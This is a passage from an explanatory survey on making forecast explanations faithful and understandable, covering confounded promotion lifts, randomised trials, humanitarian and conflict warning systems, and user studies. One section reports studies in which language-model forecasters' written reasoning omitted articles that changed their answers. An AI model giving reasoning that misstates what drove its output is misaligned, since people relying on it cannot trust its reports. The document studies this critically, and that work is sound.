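Suppose again that the shop likes to run promotions in hot weather and that its model has no temperature input. Heat raises sales of the drink by 20 crates a week, and a promotion really adds 30. Leaving out holidays, four years of sales might look like this:

| Kind of week | Number of weeks | Sales (crates) |
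|---|---|---|
| Cool, no promotion | 117 | 95 |
| Hot, no promotion | 39 | 115 |
| Cool, promotion | 10 | 125 |
| Hot, promotion | 30 | 145 |

Without the temperature, the model's best forecast is the average for each type of plan, which is 100 crates without a promotion and 140 with one, a lift of 40. But three-quarters of the promotion weeks were hot, compared with a quarter of the others. Heat adds 20 crates, so this difference of one half accounts for 10 of the 40. Heat is a *confounder*, something that affects both the shop's plans and its sales.

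Comparing the forecasts with actual sales can't reveal the error, because the error is in the baseline. The shop sold an average of 140 crates in promotion weeks, exactly as forecast, so subtracting the baseline of 100 from actual sales again gives 40. Without promotions, the shop would have sold 110 crates in those weeks, but nobody ever observed those sales.

A second model doesn't help either. It learns from the same records, so it also forecasts 100 and 140, a lift of 40. The forecasts may even be more accurate than they would be if the shop chose its promotion weeks at random, because a promotion also indicates the likely weather.

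How much the error matters depends on the decision. A manager who promotes in the usual kind of week can order 140 crates and be right on average, because the baseline is too low by as much as the lift is too high. If the manager moves the promotion to a cool week, the forecast is still 140 but the shop sells only 125. A manager working out whether the promotion pays for itself would wrongly credit it with 10 crates that sold because of the heat.

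Iyer tested two such decisions in the artificial data. When he used the network's lifts to choose the better half of the planned promotions, price cuts and displays, the chosen half had more than 99% of the true lift of the best possible half. The lifts were too large but in nearly the right order. For stock, the errors in the network's lifts, ignoring sign, added up to 44% to 48% of the total true lift. Promoting in strong weeks explains only part of this, since the figure was 34% to 35% with random plans. The 44% to 48% applies to a shop that orders stock for the lift separately. A shop that ordered the whole forecast would probably do better, because the forecasts for these weeks were 6% to 9% above actual sales.

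Confounding can also make a lift too small. If the shop used promotions to rescue cool weeks, and the shares of hot weeks in the table were swapped, the model would forecast 110 crates without a promotion and 130 with one, a lift of 20 instead of 30. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives an artificial example in which confounding reverses the sign of the effect. Salespeople offer bigger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, so the model associates discounts with lost customers, although a discount makes customers slightly more likely to stay.

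An analyst can correct for a recorded confounder. With temperature as an input, the shop's model could compare hot weeks with hot weeks and cool weeks with cool ones, and would find 30 crates in both. Dillon and colleagues describe a more general method for many such inputs. In their example, advertising has no effect on whether customers renew, but it goes mostly to active users, who renew anyway. They first predict advertising from the possible confounders, then predict renewals from the same inputs, and then test whether the leftover variation in advertising is related to the leftover variation in renewals. The method correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect. The method can't correct for an unrecorded confounder, such as a merchant's feeling that next week will be busy.

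### Experiments and natural comparisons

A randomised trial also guards against unrecorded confounders. If the manager tossed a coin each week to decide whether to run the promotion, hot weeks would be about equally common with and without it. If half the weeks in each group were hot, sales would average 135 crates with the promotion and 105 without, and the difference would be the promotion's true effect of 30 crates.

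A large trial suggests that ordinary sales data can give very misleading estimates of how prices affect sales. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, worked with a grocery chain in the American Midwest that set 389,890 prices at random, for 409 products in 82 stores, over 35 weeks. The average elasticity in those stores was −0.34. In 34 other stores, where the chain set prices as usual, the estimate was −1.97. Before the trial, the two groups of stores had given estimates of −2.05 and −1.63, so differences between the stores probably don't explain the gap. Controlling for promotions, leaving out temporary discounts and using several standard statistical corrections did not close it. Bray and colleagues suspect that the chain's prices respond to demand in ways that these corrections miss.

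Some of the gap may have other causes. Two reviewers raise objections in The Unjournal's published evaluations, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. One of them, Lars Roemheld, calculates that with an elasticity of −0.34 the chain could raise prices by 20%, sell about 7% less and take in 12% more money. A grocer with thin profits would presumably have done so already. He also points out that 93% of the ordinary price changes were temporary discounts, and that shoppers may not have noticed the trial's changes if nobody advertised them. The other reviewer thinks that a formula with a single elasticity for all price levels may be too simple. These are reasonable doubts about the exact figure of −0.34, but a shop still should not assume that a model trained on its own past prices has learned what a price change would do.

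Nobody can assign storms or outbreaks of fighting at random, and many shops are unwilling to run trials. The usual substitute for a randomized trial is *difference in differences*, which compares the change in one place with the change over the same period in similar places. Suppose one shop raises its regular price and its weekly sales fall from 100 crates to 92, while sales in nearby shops with unchanged prices fall from 100 to 97. The estimated effect of the price rise is a loss of 5 crates a week. This is correct only if the first shop's sales would otherwise have fallen by 3 crates too. If a new competitor opened across the road in the same week, the estimate would mix its effect with that of the price rise.

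### The same checks on real sales

Iyer also audited the network on nine real data sets, six of them product categories from Dominick's. He divided the data into 48 test windows, each forecast by a model trained on earlier weeks. With the network's own definition of a week with nothing planned, the sums were right in all 48 windows. With Iyer's definition, which can use a different regular price, they were right in 5. In an earlier version of the audit, some items had no recent price, and the network calculated their baselines using an average price or a placeholder of 1.0. Correct sums therefore show little until someone has checked the baseline prices.

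In the price-direction check, a deeper price cut lowered the forecast in 29% to 83% of steps across the Dominick's categories, and restricting the test to prices the model had seen before barely changed this. A merchant who used the model to find out whether a bigger discount would sell more would often get the wrong answer, even though the model's ordinary forecasts were accurate. Across 703 versions of the network, the number of checks passed had a correlation of only 0.02 with forecast error, so accuracy was no guide to the quality of the explanations in general.

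None of these results shows whether the lifts were correct, so Iyer looked for a measured effect to compare them with. Dominick's deliberately changed prices in some of its stores in the early 1990s, but the public files do not record which stores or when. Iyer searched for stores whose regular prices differed from their neighbours' for at least 12 weeks and found 54 cases, 38 of which had enough similar stores for a difference-in-differences estimate. The estimated elasticity over the first eight weeks was −0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to 0.01. The network's elasticity was −0.73 and LightGBM's was −0.63, both about twice the estimate.

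This benchmark is too weak to show that either model is wrong. When Iyer moved the start dates back by 26 weeks, to a time when prices had not changed, the same method gave an elasticity of −0.26, almost as large as the real estimate. Of the 38 intervals for these false dates, 42% excluded zero, when only about 5% should have. Many prices had also begun to move before the dates Iyer's search identified, which would make the measured effect too small. The estimate over the full length of each case was −0.52, which is more convincing, but its interval, from −0.81 to −0.23, still overlaps the range for the false dates.

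The benchmark also covers only lasting changes in regular prices. Iyer found no public retail data with a comparable measurement for promotions, so planners have no public data for checking promotional lift, the figure they read most often. A retailer can make that measurement itself. A regional director with forty shops could run next month's promotion in twenty chosen at random, record the start date, and compare sales between the two groups.

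## Presenting the explanation to people without technical training

Attribution software usually produces a list of input names and numbers. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: -0.15" for a forecast of a household's electricity use. This means that heavy use last week raised the forecast and the time of year lowered it, but few homeowners could work that out.

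The shop's manager needs the explanation in crates. For the busiest week of the year, it might read:

> With nothing planned, the forecast for next week would be 100 crates. With the holiday it is 120, and with the promotion as well it is 190. Only one week a year has both, so this forecast is less certain than usual. The model has no information about the weather or other shops' offers.

The baseline comes first because the manager can check it. A manager who knows that an ordinary week now sells 130 crates will see that 100 is too low. Using running totals also avoids dividing between the two events the 30 crates that appear only when they coincide. If head office cancels the promotion, the manager can read the new forecast of 120 crates directly from the explanation.

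If a model has many drivers, the explanation should name only the largest two or three, since too much detail can overwhelm readers. The others can be combined as "everything else" so that the entries still add up to the forecast's difference from the baseline. The analyst should check what that entry contains, because a driver that raises the forecast by 40 crates and another that lowers it by 38 would appear there as an increase of only 2.

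Past errors can show how uncertain a forecast is. Suppose the shop sold between 125 and 155 crates in 16 of the last 20 weeks when a promotion was the only event. That description is easier to understand than "80% prediction interval". The range applies to the forecast of 140, not to the lift of 40, which no one can check against the shop's sales records.

A bar chart explaining the busiest week has four bars. The first runs from 0 to 100 and is labelled "nothing planned". The second floats from 100 to 120 for the holiday, the third from 120 to 190 for the promotion, and the last runs from 0 to 190. The scale must start at zero, because starting at 90 would make the last bar ten times as tall as the first, although the forecast is less than twice the baseline. A thin line on the last bar can show the range.

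The shorter wording "the promotion adds 70 crates" sounds like a claim about how much more customers will buy, but the calculation shows only that the model's forecast is 70 crates higher with the promotion. In the earlier example of a shop that promoted in hot weather, the model's lift was 40 crates and the true effect was 30. The accurate wording for that shop is "With the promotion, the forecast is 140", because "the promotion adds 40 crates" overstates the effect by 10. A retailer that has measured the effect in a randomised trial can use causal wording with the trial's figure.

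### Foresight and AHEAD

The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation that works in 40 countries, has used a forecasting system called Foresight since 2020. It predicts how many people in a country will have been displaced by conflict, poverty and other pressures, up to three years ahead. *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) describes how the council and IBM built it. They interviewed staff from 13 field offices, who wanted to understand causes and were concerned about poor data. The staff also wanted timely information, backed by solid analysis, with its limitations clearly stated.

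Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, report that users preferred to see errors as percentages rather than as mean squared errors, and that aid agencies already compare their plans with outcomes as percentages. Percentages are easier to interpret. If a model forecasts 900,000 displaced people and the true number is 1 million, the error is 10%, but the squared error is 10 billion. Since a percentage doesn't show the number of people affected, it is best to give both figures. An error of 10% is 100,000 people in this example but 1,000 in a country with 10,000 displaced people.

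An average error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. In 214 forecasts for past years in 26 countries, Foresight's median error was 11% but its mean error was 19%, because some errors were very large. The system has particular trouble forecasting sudden escalations, and 60% of its forecasts were too low. According to Nair and colleagues, it would have missed the flight of nearly a million Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017. A country director who knew only that half the errors were below 11% would be badly prepared for a crisis like that.

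Foresight's range runs from the estimated 25th to 75th percentile, so about half of outcomes should fall outside it. Nair and colleagues call it a confidence interval, which many readers would take to mean near certainty. They also had too little data to test whether the range was accurate.

Analysts can ask Foresight what would happen if, for example, conflict rose by 5% or the economy shrank by 2%. The obvious method is to change the inputs and run the forecast model again. But the model, which combines many decision trees, had learned from sparse data, and its forecasts were not robust when the inputs changed. Nair and colleagues therefore fitted a separate linear model to a few inputs for each theme, such as conflict or the economy, and used it to estimate elasticities. If the main forecast is 1 million people and the elasticity for conflict is 0.4, the scenario with 5% more conflict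 gives

1,000,000 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 1,020,000

The main model did not produce the extra 20,000, so the scenario is not faithful to that model and the difference is not a lift. The retail design mentioned earlier, with one model for ordinary sales and a simpler one for the effect of the plan, avoids this problem because the simpler model contributes to every forecast.

Nair and colleagues' choice is still defensible. Rerunning the main model would have faithfully shown its erratic behaviour, and an analyst planning for more fighting mostly needs a correct answer. But they tested only the forecasts against real outcomes, not the scenarios, and elasticities estimated from past data can be confounded. For Myanmar, where data are thin, the elasticities come from a group of 25 countries. The council has also used the system to consider large shocks, including Covid-19 and a possible return of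 the Islamic State in Syria, for which a linear formula is least dependable.

Foresight also has a third kind of model, a network of links between social conditions, to help analysts understand what drives displacement. Experts helped to draw the links in workshops. Some of the links formed feedback loops, which the method does not allow, so the developers dropped the weakest link in each loop. An analyst could easily assume that the forecast, the scenarios and the network all come from one model. A label could prevent this: "This scenario comes from a simpler model than the forecast. It is based on how displacement has varied with conflict in the past."

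The council's later model, AHEAD, forecasts displacement in parts of a country three to four months in advance. Kjærum and Madsen explain its accuracy in terms of decisions. If the council acted whenever AHEAD forecast an increase of more than 1,200 people, it would make the right choice 69% of the time. It would fail to act when it should 17% of the time and act needlessly 14% of the time. A manager can weigh these two kinds of mistake against each other without knowing statistics.

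With a threshold of 10,000 people, the council would act only 12% of the time and be right 90% of the time. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because large increases are rare. The figures imply that action was needed at most 22% of the time, so never acting would have been right at least 78% of the time. Any accuracy figure for a rare event needs a comparison like this. Kjærum and Madsen also suggest combining the forecasts with reports from local people, partly because such models have trouble predicting major crises. In the Sahel, for example, fear of travelling outside towns and villages was a good indicator of future conflict.

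### What public warning systems display

The Conflict Alert System (CAST), from the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, forecasts how many violent political events will occur in each country and province. The Paris Peace Forum's *CAST the Conflict Alert System* (2023) says that users can see the factors behind each forecast and how they compare with past trends. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) reports that this feature, titled "What's driving the forecasts?", identifies the main variables. ACLED's *CAST methodology* lists the model's inputs but does not explain how ACLED calculates their influence on a forecast, so a reader can't tell what baseline the feature uses.

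CAST's dashboard also shows each forecast next to an average of past months, and the user chooses how many months to include. If a country had 100 violent events a month for nine months and then 200 a month for three, a forecast of 180 would be 44% above the twelve-month average of 125 but 10% below the three-month average of 200. One official could therefore describe the forecast as a rise and another could describe it as a fall. Any sentence that compares a forecast with the average should state the number of months, as the dashboard's settings do.

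CAST's "high" and "low" scenarios need a label too. ACLED calculates them from the errors of past forecasts, so they show how far off the forecast may be, whereas Foresight's scenarios show what might happen if conditions changed. Someone who uses both systems could easily mistake CAST's high scenario for a forecast of what would happen if, say, a ceasefire collapsed.

The website ConflictForecast shows which news topics raise or lower a country's predicted risk. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, explain that its software sorts millions of articles into 15 topics and calculates each topic's share of the news. The shares add up to 100%, so when one topic's share grows, the combined share of the others must shrink. A display could therefore show more news about fighting and less news about the economy as two drivers, even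 if only the amount of news about fighting had changed.

The site also has two kinds of model, one that uses only news and one that adds the country's history of violence. Mueller and colleagues say that the news-only model reacts much more strongly to changes in the news because it has no other information. The same articles can therefore matter much more in one model's explanation than in the other's, so the display needs to show which model produced the forecast.

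Conflict displays are especially easy to misread as lists of causes. Mueller and Rauh found that several topics are associated with a lower risk of an outbreak, but publishing more articles on those topics wouldn't necessarily prevent one. A cause may also be missing from the drivers. Mueller and colleagues point out that changes in commodity prices are central to research on the causes of conflict but do little to improve forecasts of outbreaks. In *The role of theory in conflict prediction*, Mittermaier (2026) concludes that conflict forecasts are tools for assessing risk and need qualitative analysis alongside them.

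The European Union publishes charts of the results and 22 input variables of its Global Conflict Risk Index, according to the Joint Research Centre's *About GCRI*. These charts help officials check the data, but the input charts do not show how much each variable contributed to a country's forecast.

Schincariol's own model can be explained without attribution. It searches the historical record for places where deaths from fighting followed a similar pattern, and bases its forecast on what happened next. For the border between Kenya and Somalia in 2022, the closest matches included cases from Algeria, Egypt, and Mali and Niger. An official can look up those cases and judge whether they are comparable. The explanation is faithful because the model does use these cases to make the forecast. But the model matches cases only on the pattern of deaths, so matched cases can have very different politics.

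Charts meant for planners can still be too detailed. *From Black Box to Insight* (Vu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains wildfire forecasts with charts that have one dot per input for each day before a fire. Red dots mark inputs that raised the forecast, blue dots mark inputs that lowered it, and larger dots show more influence. A full chart of the 24 inputs in the paper's Mediterranean data over 30 days would have 720 dots. The charts also cover only fires that the model correctly predicted, so planners can't learn from them what the explanation of a false alarm looks like.

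### When a language model writes the explanation

Developers can also give the attributions to a large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, and ask it to explain them in a few plain sentences. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen and colleagues produced 660 such explanations for forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecast model, the attribution method, the language model and its instructions. Language models also scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, helpfulness, and relevance to lay readers and to experts.

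The choice of language model mattered most, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, depending on the criterion. The attributions made little difference, with explanations averaging 4.28 when written with SHAP or LIME attributions and 4.24 when written without any. Without attributions, a language model has no way to determine what drove the forecast, yet its texts scored 4.49 for accuracy, compared with 4.53 for texts based on SHAP. The accuracy score measured whether a text matched the information given to the language model, so a high score is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

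Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, then tested whether such explanations help readers perform five tasks. The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same two language models that had written the explanations; no people took part. The models made 2,730 judgments, and in every task they also saw the inputs and the attributions.

| Task | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
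|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated to test a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with an altered input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically clear. The estimates for the other tasks are imprecise enough to leave room for a modest benefit.

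The placebo was an explanation of a different week's forecast. With it, the judges were right 45.8% of the time. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 with the correct explanation and 3.81 with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that showing people a text raises their confidence, whatever the text contains. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The increase with the placebo was not quite statistically significant, and the first task found no clear increase when it compared the correct explanation with none.

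More worryingly, the explanations made judges more likely to call unreliable forecasts reliable. Lukassen and colleagues falsified the household's past consumption, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, and ran the forecast model on the false figures. The language models then described the resulting attributions as if they made sense. These explanations were faithful to the forecast model, but they roughly tripled the odds that a judge would call a forecast reliable, whether the inputs were sound or false.

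People might react differently, and newer language models have overtaken the two in the study. It would still be sensible to check the inputs separately and put any warning before the explanation. For the shop, the warning might be, "Last week's recorded sales are the lowest in three years. Check them before using this forecast." A short explanation like the manager's needs only fixed text with blanks for the numbers, which avoids the risk of an invented reason from a language model.

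### When a language model makes the forecast

Language models can also forecast events themselves by reading news articles, writing out their reasoning and giving a probability. The written reasoning may not explain the forecast. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale is not evidence of what drove a prediction.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one article at a time from the material given to a small model trained for forecasting, then ran it again. In 460 cases, this changed the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs with the same articles, so a reader of the reasoning would have had no sign that the article mattered.

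The reasoning was more revealing when Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it for 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it for only 2.5%. The researchers also made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning first. Its answer matched its usual one on 67% of the test questions, and reasoning first improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So for most questions, the reasoning seems to support an answer the model would have given anyway.

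Larger language models may give better explanations of their own decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) prompted models to edit a text so that their decision about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. However, with one prompting method, the edits looked more like human reasoning but were less faithful.

It also matters whether the reasoning fits the number that follows it, though a good fit doesn't show that the reasoning produced the number. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used a language model to grade this fit, among other things, and found large differences between forecasters. People who graded 170 of the predictions gave similar scores, within half a point out of 4 on average.

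The baseline comparison works for these forecasters too. An analyst can run the model several times with an article about troop movements and several times without it, then compare the average probabilities. If the averages are 30% with the article and 22% without it, the analyst can tell the official, "Without the report of troop movements, the forecast would be 22%." This describes how the model behaves, whether or not its written reasoning mentions the report.

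### Explanation Cards

The Explanation Cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 state what a reader may and may not conclude from an explanation. The supplier of the explanation has to work this out because the reader usually can't. The card for a rejected loan applicant, for example, warns that changing jobs or a change in the number of dependants might alter the decision even if the applicant saves the recommended amount.

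Their second card is for a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction of heart disease. In one example, the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients, but raising one patient's age and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the prediction, because age also affects the contributions of other inputs. From the SHAP values alone, the doctor might think that this patient's predicted risk would rise with age. The card shows the range of changes in the prediction when the software varies the age of similar patients. If the range is very wide, the doctor should not use the SHAP values to judge the effect of age.

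A card for the shop's busiest week might include these statements:

| The manager may conclude | The manager may not conclude |
|---|---|
| Without the promotion, the forecast would be 120 crates. | Without the promotion, customers would buy 120 crates. |
| In a week with no holiday, the same promotion raises the forecast by 40 crates. | Every promotion raises the forecast by 70 crates. |
| These figures apply to the planned discount. | A deeper discount would raise the forecast further. |

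The analyst has to check each statement on the left by running the model. The last statement on the right might be true, but in Iyer's audit a deeper price cut often lowered the forecast. If the analyst tries several larger discounts and the forecast rises each time, the analyst can add that statement to the card. Software can then fill in the numbers each week.

Günther and colleagues think the cards could help suppliers comply with the EU's AI Act. From December 2027, the Act will require suppliers of "high-risk" systems to give users the information they need to interpret the output. A shop's sales forecast would probably not count as high-risk. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users, and leave later studies to find out whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

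## Experiments comparing global, local and contrastive explanations

To find out which kind of explanation works best, researchers usually give several groups the same advice with different explanations. Participants in an early experiment of this kind faced a problem like the shop manager's, because they had to decide how much to make before they knew how much would sell.

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) had 449 people in the United States run an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days. Each morning, players saw a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time and chose how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. A cup cost about half a coin to make and sold for one coin, and players couldn't keep unsold cups for the next day. Demand was 8 to 10 cups on a sunny day, 3 to 7 on a cloudy day and 0 to 2 on a rainy day. Players kept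 their winnings, but a coin was worth only two US cents.

From day 3, after the player had chosen a number of cups, an advisor recommended a number, and the player could switch to it. The advice followed the same rules for everyone, and only the text around it differed.

| Group | Players | What the text told them |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 84 | The recommendation comes from a human advisor. |
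| No explanation | 104 | The recommendation comes from an algorithm. |
| Global | 89 | The algorithm uses several years of data from lemonade stands. |
| Feature-based | 87 | It also uses the player's previous sales and market demand. |
| Performance-based | 85 | It uses the lemonade-stand data and is 90% certain. |

The "global" and "feature-based" explanations were single sentences that showed no calculation. Players in the feature-based group learned that their previous sales mattered, but not whether those sales had raised or lowered the recommendation. A real local explanation might have read, "Make 9 cups rather than 5, because the forecast is sunny rather than cloudy." There was also no forecast model to explain, because on most days the experimenters set the advice equal to the upcoming demand. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to different descriptions of an advisor,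 and its results may not apply to explanations that contain real attributions.

On day 3, 73% of the players who read about the 90% certainty took the advice, compared with an average of 57% for the other explanations. The global and feature-based texts made no clear difference. After four days of perfect advice, 85.5% of all players took it on day 7. That day the weather forecast was sunny and the advisor recommended 10 cups, but there were no customers.

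The next day, only 61% took the advice. The share fell from its day-7 level by 41% among players with no explanation, by 21% in the performance-based group and by 16% in the feature-based group. The advice was accurate again from day 8, so continuing to take it was the right decision, and both explanations seem to have helped.

The evidence for this is weak, however. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and Ben David and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Players who had read about the certainty were also somewhat less likely than those with no explanation to take the advice on day 7, so their adoption rate had less room to drop. It is also unclear which explanation helped players recover their confidence. Adoption had risen only to 66% by day 10. Ben David and colleagues credit the performance-based explanation with the better recovery,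 but the effect in their regressions is larger for the feature-based one, and neither result is statistically clear.

Convenience had a larger effect than any of the texts. On day 11, players gained the option to let the advisor decide without showing them its number, and adoption jumped to 94%.

On the last day, players who had received explanations with the algorithm's advice offered an average of 1.8 coins to keep receiving it, compared with 1.0 coin for players who had received advice alone. Offers did not differ clearly between the three types of explanation. By a rough calculation, a player who already made the best use of the weather forecast would have earned only about 0.8 coins more a day with perfect advice. The players who received explanations therefore offered about twice what a day's advice was worth, though some may have thought they were paying for several days.

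The experiment also can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. The explanation texts were the same on day 7 as on every other day, so nobody could have used them to notice that day's mistake.

### Local and global explanations from real models

Radensky, Downey and colleagues used explanations from a working model in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021). Their program, Semantic Sanity, recommends computer-science papers by giving each word or two-word phrase a weight. The global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to the user's topic, and the local explanation listed two to four terms that accounted for a single recommendation.

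Thirty researchers used the program for up to 15 minutes to improve their recommendations. Half tried the local and global explanations separately, in random order, and the other half had both together. Those with both were more confident that they could explain how the program should change, but none of the differences remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The participants also seemed to find the local explanations less useful than the global one. Nine of the 30 said they forgot about the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one mentioned not using the global explanation. This may be partly because of the screen layout, or because the program added some randomness to the local terms to give users a wider choice of terms to adjust. People who also had the global explanation wanted less of this variety, perhaps because they could adjust terms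 in the global explanation and wanted the local one only to explain.

Radensky and colleagues then tested 30 researchers on two tasks. They had to identify the irrelevant papers among six recommendations, and predict which of three other papers the program would rank last. No kind of explanation led to significantly better results, and the earlier advantage in confidence did not reappear. For one of the two topics, people with both kinds of explanation took longer to identify irrelevant papers, but this comparison was unplanned and involved only seven or eight people in each group. A follow-up study with time limits found no clear advantage for any kind of explanation.

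Explanations may have made little difference because the researchers could judge a paper by reading its title and abstract. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this idea. In the studies it reviews, global explanations tended to help people judge predictions made from data, such as someone's risk of committing another crime, but only added work when people could check the answer by reading a text. A sales forecast is more like the first case, since the manager can't check it by looking at the drink. Global explanations might therefore help more in the shop than they helped these researchers.

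A larger and more recent experiment included a forecasting chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts, once alone and once with a text written by a language model. Four charts were local explanations and three were global, including partial dependence plots for bicycle rentals. On five-point scales, the texts raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the predictions by 0.26. The gains were about equal for local and global charts.

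These ratings do not show whether participants understood the charts better or made better decisions. The texts may also have raised trust by giving participants evidence that the system worked, rather than by explaining the charts. Truss and colleagues told the language model to mention any improvements in accuracy from the original studies, so participants who saw a chart of a faulty circuit board also read that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

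Truss and colleagues found that most of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Actual understanding can reduce trust if the model is bad. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust when people saw charts explaining biased models. A clear explanation should reduce people's trust in a model that relies on something it shouldn't.

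Combining local and global explanations may also help because people differ in which they use. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants trusted the more certain models and based their choices about equally on local and global explanations.

### A small study of interactive explanations

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared explanations with different levels of detail rather than local and global explanations. Fifteen people reviewed loan applications with help from two programs, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65% accurate. Each person received one of four kinds of explanation and then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

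| Explanation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Importance of each input | 3.51 |
| More detail and context | 3.87 |
| Interactive, with questions about other inputs | 4.22 |

Each average in this neat pattern comes from only about four people. Sunny reports that the differences are statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests they would not be if each person were counted only once. Sunny also states that 15 people were enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but detecting one reliably across four groups would take well over a hundred.

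Higher trust was not necessarily a good result either. Sunny reports that participants were more accepting of even the less accurate program if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The program recorded participants' decisions, but the paper does not report how often they followed good and bad recommendations, so the study provides no evidence on whether they relied on the program appropriately.

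### Predicting what a person would have chosen

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a contrastive explanation that used the choice a person would probably have made as its foil. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities.

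The program recommends pilates for Natalie. An ordinary explanation gives the participant every reason in favour of pilates, including that it is low in intensity and usually done indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation first states that many people would choose resistance training, then that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates is better for flexibility. It leaves out reasons that do not distinguish the two.

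The researchers found the foil by training a model on the choices of people who had done the task without help. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, supplied the correct recommendations and identified the differences between the two exercises. A language model then turned those differences into sentences.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without the program's help, and then another five alone to measure what they had learned. The program was right on 10 of the 14 questions and recommended a common mistake on the other four. One group saw a randomly chosen foil instead of a predicted one. Another group chose an answer first and then saw an explanation that used that answer as the foil.

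| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | Correct with the program's help | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 32% | 31% (no help) | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Person's own choice as foil | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |

People learned more from explanations with the predicted foil than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), but the difference was modest, at about 2.4 correct answers out of five compared with 2.0. It is less clear that predicting the foil was better than choosing it at random (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable alternative for most characters.

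People did not learn significantly more from explanations that used their actual choice as the foil than from the ordinary explanation. These explanations also made them feel less competent and less free to decide for themselves, perhaps because the program seemed to be correcting them. A shop may therefore do better to show an explanation with the forecast than to ask the manager for a number and then criticise it.

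Contrastive explanations did not help people decide when to accept a recommendation. Judging by the figures, participants with the program's help accepted about 73% of its correct recommendations and nearly 60% of its wrong ones. They would have scored 71% by accepting everything, higher than any group scored. When the program was wrong, people with its help chose correctly only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone.

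The choice of foil may be partly to blame. When the recommendation was wrong, the program compared it with another wrong answer that people were less likely to choose. The explanation could then accurately list the recommendation's advantages and still lead people to a bad choice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a similar problem with explanations based on rules or examples, which often persuaded people to rely on predictions even when the predictions were wrong.

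The experiment also found almost no correlation between how competent participants felt and how much they had learned. This is a reason to doubt studies that only ask people how much they understand. Checking managers' orders is therefore a better way to evaluate an explanation than asking managers what they think of it.

### Shorter explanations of what a program did

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that pursue goals by choosing among possible plans. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who has better coffee is out of the office. The explanation of why it took its own card *instead of borrowing one* has only two parts: it had its own card, and it preferred using that to borrowing one.

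Winikoff first measured how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, using 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once a full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became, which is a practical advantage for a model with many drivers.

The test with human participants covered two systems, a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. They saw a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 of the 161 people who responded, after excluding some for failing attention checks and another 27 for inconsistent answers about trust.

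Median trust, on a five-point scale, was as follows.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 to 3.17 | 3.0 to 3.17 |

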